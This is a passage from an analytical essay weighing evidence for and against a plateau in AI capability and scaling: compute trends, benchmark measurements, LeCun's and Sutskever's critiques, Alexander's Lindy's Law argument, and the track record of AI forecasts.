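GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the trend of earlier releases would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't attempt this. One was a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. The other was that training models to reason gave similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

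Both reasons could be temporary. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that companies would return to larger pretraining runs once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The public record is still consistent with that forecast, since the largest known run, Grok 4's, is half that size.

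Of the five claims, a slowdown in training compute therefore has the best support from 2025. But capability kept rising. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen since the start of the year from about 5% to 25%, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from about 10% to 25%. They noted that these gains had come largely without larger training runs, and took this as a sign that researchers had more techniques left to discover and that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

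That is a reasonable argument against a general plateau, but it doesn't support the argument from scaling, because the gains came mostly from a change of method.

### The acceleration of 2026

Capability had started to rise faster before the newspapers reported a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. The growth of METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024. Both dates are approximate because they come from fitted breaks, but they are close to the arrival of reasoning models.

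In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Across the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted best, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than accelerating continuously. METR's study of Anthropic then found a further speedup after October 2025.

The measurements could mislead in either direction. Lewis suggests that the 2024 speedup may be an artefact shared by the Epoch index and METR's horizons, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the speedup is real. Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks exaggerate progress on messy real work, but OpenAI's agents still improved a lot on such work between March and October.

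The acceleration makes a general plateau in capability very hard to defend, but it affects the five claims differently.

- It weakens the case that the scaling law had bent for good, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply again in 2026. Better methods deserve some of the credit, so the fall doesn't show that the old law held.
- It has little bearing on whether training compute slowed. Anthropic made most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so capability can rise quickly without record-breaking training runs.
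- It strengthens the claim that tests have saturated. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, went from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year.

For the architecture, the new results only raise the level below which a ceiling can't lie, assuming that the models behind them are transformers.

### LeCun's case from architecture

Yann LeCun is doubtful about scaling LLMs because of how they are designed. He wants to replace their prediction of the exact next token with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and then predicts the summary, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the precise movement of every leaf in a video. According to Transformer, LeCun hopes to combine this with a system that acts, learns from the consequences and plans by predicting what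 its actions would do. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

The best evidence for his view is how much experience current systems need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Waymo's system isn't an LLM, but LLMs learn slowly too, and their parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models were close to learning on the job as people do, developers wouldn't need to pay for special training in how to use a web browser or Excel. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that models also struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

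These are serious weaknesses, but they mostly concern how models learn. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun mainly disagrees about what the network should predict and how it should gain experience, which are questions of training method more than architecture. His objection therefore applies to premise 2, that training reaches a capable model as compute grows, and not to premise 1.

Slow learning also doesn't imply a low ceiling. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person may still surpass people in fields where it can easily get that much practice, such as mathematics and programming. One could test LeCun's view against his critics' by checking whether LLMs stop improving at a specific task, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar house, while a system like his continues to improve. No such comparison exists yet. Transformer finds little hard evidence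 that scaling will stop working soon.

### The case from returns to scale

Ilya Sutskever, who helped demonstrate the power of scaling with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, argues that the scale is already so large that new ideas will matter more than further increases. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and says that the field is now returning to research "just with big computers". This claim about the value of scaling doesn't require transformers to have a ceiling, and it fits what happened in 2025 fairly well.

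Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, makes a similar case in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, with examples of small models that overtook much larger ones. Falcon 180B was a leading open model in 2023, but a year later Llama 3 8B outscored it with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

The example is less extreme when measured in compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. That is still a striking gain in one year, and it shows that a better method can beat a larger scale. It doesn't show that scale had stopped helping, since Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was clearly better than the 8B one.

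Hooker also sat on the panel behind the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford published in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but says it is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel thinks new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

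This is mostly a claim about premise 3, that compute can keep growing, and not about what a transformer can represent. The panel does not forecast a plateau in capability, and it also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Longer reasoning uses compute too, so part of what the panel describes is a shift from one kind of scaling to another.

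The AI100 report is compatible with the AI Index, also from Stanford, which says that AI capability "is not plateauing", because the AI100 claim is about inputs to a particular method, not about what models can do. Quoting only the headlines could make the two reports look contradictory.

The panel's remark that AI "is not yet paying its way" refers to economic statistics and companies' returns, which depend on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt the technology. Poor returns could discourage investors and so end the growth of compute, but they don't measure what models can do.

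### Alexander on new paradigms

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to the critics in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that even if LLMs can never match human intelligence, human-level AI may not be far away, because a new kind of system may arrive soon and developers would scale it quickly.

To estimate how soon, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which the wait for the next event depends on the time since the last one. If T years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

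T/(T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The chance of waiting more than three more years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the next design would start with the data centers that already exist.

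He adds that companies won't risk much on new designs while scaling LLMs still improves results. If scaling LLMs stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the alternatives they already know about, after which scaling would resume where it left off.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats "LLMs aren't enough" as proof that there is plenty of time. But Lindy's Law also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance on the scale of the transformer. Alexander plausibly argues that growth in the number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contribution, should make the wait shorter than that, but the formula doesn't establish this.

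Alexander's estimate of a few months of confusion is a guess. If companies neglect alternatives while LLMs are working, as he expects, those alternatives will be largely untested at scale when companies need them. If a new design did take over, the gain would come from a new method. His argument therefore supports the view that AI will keep progressing, but not the claim that scaling a given method brings unlimited gains.

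### Why a trend can't certify its own continuation

Alexander recommends forecasting AI by extrapolating from current scaling. The trouble is that a curve approaching a ceiling can look exponential for most of its history. The standard example is the logistic curve, which grows at the rate

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

where y is the quantity, K is its ceiling and r is the growth rate it would have without one. When y is 10% of K, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the curve is growing only 10% more slowly than an exponential.

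Suppose some measure of AI starts at 1% of its ceiling and would double every four months if it had no ceiling.

| Months | Logistic curve (share of ceiling) | Exponential curve | Logistic doubling time at the current pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 14 | 10% | 11% | 4.4 months |
| 20 | 25% | 33% | 5.3 months |
| 27 | 50% | 99% | 8 months |
| 39 | 90% | 891% | 40 months |

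After 14 months, an analyst would have to distinguish a score of 10 from a score of 11. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than that, so the difference would be undetectable. The exponential forecast would not be too high by a factor of two until about a year later.

Analysts disagree even about this trend's recent past. *METR time horizons now 10x year* shows the same measurements with three continuations, in which horizons keep doubling every 7 months, double every 3.5 months, or double faster at first and then return to doubling every 7 months by the end of 2026. It also warns that the faster trend may reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which developers work on disproportionately.

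The long trend of rising processor clock speeds stopped abruptly. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and by 2004 its fastest ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast. Speeds doubled every 2.7 years on average. At that rate, chips would now run at more than 1,000 gigahertz, but the fastest on sale reach about 6. Chipmakers had relied on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, and when they could no longer do so, faster chips became too hot. No one could have predicted this from the trend alone. Computing kept improving because chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead.

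Airliner speed levelled off for commercial reasons. The Boeing 707 carried passengers at about 900 kilometres an hour in the late 1950s, and airliners fly at about the same speed today. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, but it burned too much fuel for most airlines.

In both cases, engineers had shown that higher speeds were possible. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. A demonstration proves that a level is reachable, but progress can still stop below it if going further isn't worth the cost. Developers might likewise stop making larger AI models because cheaper methods are good enough, even if every scaling law still held.

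### The record of betting against the trend

Trends often continue longer than doubters expect, as AI progress recently has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

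| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
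| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people on both tests. He says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, which makes early progress easy to underrate.

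METR's findings in November fit the same pattern. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Extrapolating inputs correctly doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra projected the growth of compute and compared it with estimates of how much an AI would need to match human intelligence, in order to predict when that would happen. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of her assumptions held up remarkably well, but that her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. That verdict is provisional, since human-level AI hasn't arrived.

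A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and loud predictions tend to be extreme. Todd's evidence comes mostly from panels and surveys that asked many people the same questions, so it is a better guide to what informed people expected.

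His results are a strong reason not to assume that AI progress is about to slow to its earlier rate. But they cover only 18 months, and the misses aren't independent, because many of them come from underestimating the same trend. A similar review of processor forecasts in 2003, just before that trend ended, would have shown that people who doubted it had been wrong for three decades.

A good record on short forecasts is also weak evidence that long ones will be right. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of ending in any given year. While it lasts, a forecaster who always predicts one more year will be right nine times out of ten, but the chance that it lasts ten more years is only about 35%.
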